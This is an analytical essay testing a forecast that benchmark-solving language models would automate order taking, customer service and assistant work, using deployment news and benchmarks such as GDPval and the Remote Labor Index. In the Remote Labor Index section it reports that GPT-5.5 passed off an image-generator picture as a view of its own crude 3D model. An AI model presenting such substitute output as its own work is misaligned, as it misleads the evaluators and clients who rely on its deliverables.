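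Deployment also takes time, because a chain has to connect the software to its menus, prices and tills and then install it in thousands of restaurants. More than 890 Taco Bell drive-throughs had voice AI in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026). Nearly all of McDonald's roughly 14,000 US restaurants were still without its new system that summer. The McDonald's delay reflects the company's caution after its first trial more than what the models could do.

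Customers may also refuse to use a system that works, which benchmarks of language ability can't predict. In Entrepreneur's *Burger King Is Rethinking AI Drive-Thrus*, a Burger King executive says that some people drive away because they don't want to talk to a bot. The chain was still testing AI at 50 to 70 restaurants but planned to let customers choose a person. Surveys cited in Dagens PS's *Snabbmatskedjorna satsar allt på AI, kunderna vill fortfarande ha en människa*, a Swedish article on fast-food chains, suggest that this reluctance is common. In one from February 2026, 79% of Americans strongly preferred a person for customer service in general, and that share had stayed stable as the technology improved. In a British survey, about a third of people said they would choose AI if it meant lower prices.

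### Customer service in writing

Written customer service doesn't require speech recognition, and companies began using language models for it early. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 support workers at a software company in "Generative AI at Work" (2023). The company gradually introduced an assistant, built on a GPT model, that read each chat and suggested replies the worker could use, edit or ignore. Workers with access to it resolved 14% more issues per hour on average. The gain was about 34% for the least experienced workers and close to zero for the most experienced.

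Most of these workers got the assistant between late 2020 and 2021, when fine-tuned models were just beginning to solve SuperGLUE and general models were still well short of it. Useful help with customer service arrived before the condition in Finnveden's forecast had been met. He had allowed for this, since fine-tuning can automate some tasks early. But the assistant raised workers' output without taking over their conversations, so it is evidence only that models could assist with the job.

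In February 2024, about a year after GPT-4's release, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, the equivalent of 700 full-time workers. In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

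Klarna kept the assistant, so this was a partial retreat. The announcement shows that a general model could handle a large volume of routine chats within a year of GPT-4's release. The rehiring suggests that the remaining chats were harder or more important to customers than the company had assumed, which fits the researcher's expectation about the last tenth of the work. Both statements came from Klarna, and neither included an independent measure of how many problems the assistant had solved.

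There is little sign of a wider effect on jobs so far. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, summarizes an international survey in which 78% of firms used AI but executives reported almost no net change in employment over three years. Firms could still have automated some tasks and given people other work. The survey result is consistent with Finnveden's expectation that near-perfect scores would not be enough to automate most human work.

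### Personal and research assistants

Finnveden's examples of personal assistant work included scheduling, booking appointments and sending routine emails. Models need to operate software to do these tasks, and they have become fairly good at it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer through its screen, and took about 40 minutes per task. The best model scored 88.1% on a Scale Labs test of calling other programs through a standard interface.

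The assistant in the example of Amir and Ruth also needed to notice that it didn't know about Amir's deadline. Scale Labs tests this ability with HiL-Bench, which requires a model to recognize gaps in its information and ask well-aimed questions. The highest score in October 2026 was 79.7, by Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0, and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3. If the 2020 benchmarks were a good guide to this ability, as Finnveden suggested, we would expect models to score higher on HiL-Bench three and a half years after GPT-4.

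None of these scores shows how many people have let software manage their calendars.

Research assistance, in Finnveden's sense, covers copy-editing, finding citations, summarizing papers and writing routine code. Scale Labs lists Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2 and at 98.0% on its hard part. The test uses software problems from public open-source projects, so the model may have been trained on some of the code, which could have raised its scores. On tests of broader programming work, the best models scored 59% at restructuring code without changing what it does, 67% at writing tests and 63% at answering questions about a large body of code.

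To find citations, a model has to avoid guessing when it lacks the answer, and progress on this has been less even. According to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, Opus 5 led several tests of office work when it appeared in July 2026. But on a test of factual knowledge, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer on 50% of the questions it didn't get right. This hallucination rate was 14 points higher than its predecessor's. A model that can search the web will invent fewer references than this rate suggests, though somebody still has to check them.

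The forecast did well on code, although Finnveden acknowledged that none of his benchmarks tested it directly. He assumed that code was about as hard as other language tasks, because GPT-3 already wrote it well, and that it would improve in line with them. He based that assumption on GPT-3's coding ability rather than on tests of pronouns or entailment.

### GDPval

Several organizations have since built tests from paid work that resemble jobs much more closely than SuperGLUE did. OpenAI released one, GDPval, in September 2025. According to Gizmodo, the first version covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks. One kind of task, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*, is emailing a reply to a dissatisfied customer, which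 is close to the first job Finnveden named.

Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and the score is the share of comparisons the model wins or ties. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* gives a score of 13.7% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. When the benchmark launched, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, just under 50%. In December 2025, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

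More recent results often use a different scale. Artificial Analysis runs GDPval tasks itself and converts comparisons between models into Elo ratings. Claude Opus 5 reached 1861 in July 2026, over 100 points ahead of Claude Fable 5. A 100-point lead means judges would prefer the leading model's work about 64% of the time. The ratings don't measure how often either model matches a professional, so an employer can't convert them into a share of tasks ready for automation.

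GDPval tasks are also more clearly defined than the work in most jobs. Each comes with a brief and ends with one finished product, while a support worker first has to ask questions to find out what the customer's problem is. OpenAI acknowledged this limit and said it would build tests with more interaction.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index uses larger projects and a stricter standard. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety collected 550 completed projects from freelancers on Upwork and kept 240, including architectural plans, animations, product designs and data analysis. The projects took a person a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. Three trained evaluators compare the model's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate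 is the share of projects where the model's work passes.

| Date of result | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.25% |

GPT-6 Astra was just behind Opus 5.5 in October 2026, with 20.83%. The difference between them is a single project out of 240.

The rise reflects both better models and more resources for each project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the July systems had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. That budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, compared with $30 when the test began. Employers can buy these advantages too, so the higher rate is real, but it overstates how much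 the models improved.

The Center also found that it could not replace the human evaluators. An automated judge estimated that GPT-5.5 had completed 17.9% of projects acceptably, while people put the figure at 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of its own crude 3D model. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice the substitution.

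Models also did no worse on longer projects. Success rates were flat or rose slightly with the time a person had needed, unlike in METR's software tasks. A forecaster who judged a project's difficulty by its length would have done badly here.

The low automation rate is weak evidence against Finnveden's forecast, because most of these projects require work with images, sound or 3D models. The Index also excludes projects with direct client contact, and Scale Labs gives customer service as an example. The rate is stronger evidence against the broader idea that models that solve language benchmarks are ready for remote work in general. By October 2026, models had far surpassed the level that SuperGLUE tests, but they still failed almost four in five of these projects.

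The results are more favorable on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 professional tasks that a program can check. The best model passed 45.9% of them, although its average score was 77.4%. Much of its work was evidently good but incomplete or wrong in some detail, which may be acceptable when a model assists a professional but not when it replaces one.

In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to track real usefulness. But they note that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so high scores would not mean that a whole profession could run without people.

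### What one history can show about the method

The record is a better test of Finnveden's scaling curves than of his inference from benchmark scores to job automation. The curves gave numerical predictions, and three later models came close to them on average. His claim about jobs had no date of its own and no measure of success. He allowed that fine-tuning could bring automation before models reached the predicted scores, or that it could come years later, so neither early nor late automation could refute the claim.

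The forecast would have been clearly refuted if skilled teams had repeatedly failed to adapt a general model with near-perfect scores to order taking. That hasn't happened. But staff still step in more than three years after GPT-4, and this slower progress counts against his phrase "quite easily". How much depends on whether GPT-4 had met his standard, which its published results don't settle.

The three jobs are also not independent tests, because they all depend on the same few families of models, which improved at almost everything between 2020 and 2026. Someone who had never heard of SuperGLUE but expected routine language work to be partly automated during the 2020s would have made much the same forecast. Finnveden also took his jobs from researcher Ajeya Cotra's list of tasks with quick feedback, so they were among the most likely to be automated from the start.

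Suppose a forecaster gives the method a 50% chance of being sound. If it is sound, she thinks there was an 80% chance that software would complete most AI drive-through orders by 2026. She puts the chance at 60% if the method is unsound, because restaurant chains were working on the problem anyway. Seeing it happen raises her confidence in the method from 50% to only about 57%.

A stronger test would rank a long list of jobs in advance by how closely their subtasks resemble solved benchmarks, then check whether the jobs at the top were automated first. Finnveden's short list hints that such a ranking might not predict the order well. He thought the benchmarks were most relevant to understanding ambiguous requests and finding information in text, which is much of what order takers and support workers do. People still have to intervene in both jobs. The best test scores have come in routine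 programming, which none of his benchmarks measured.
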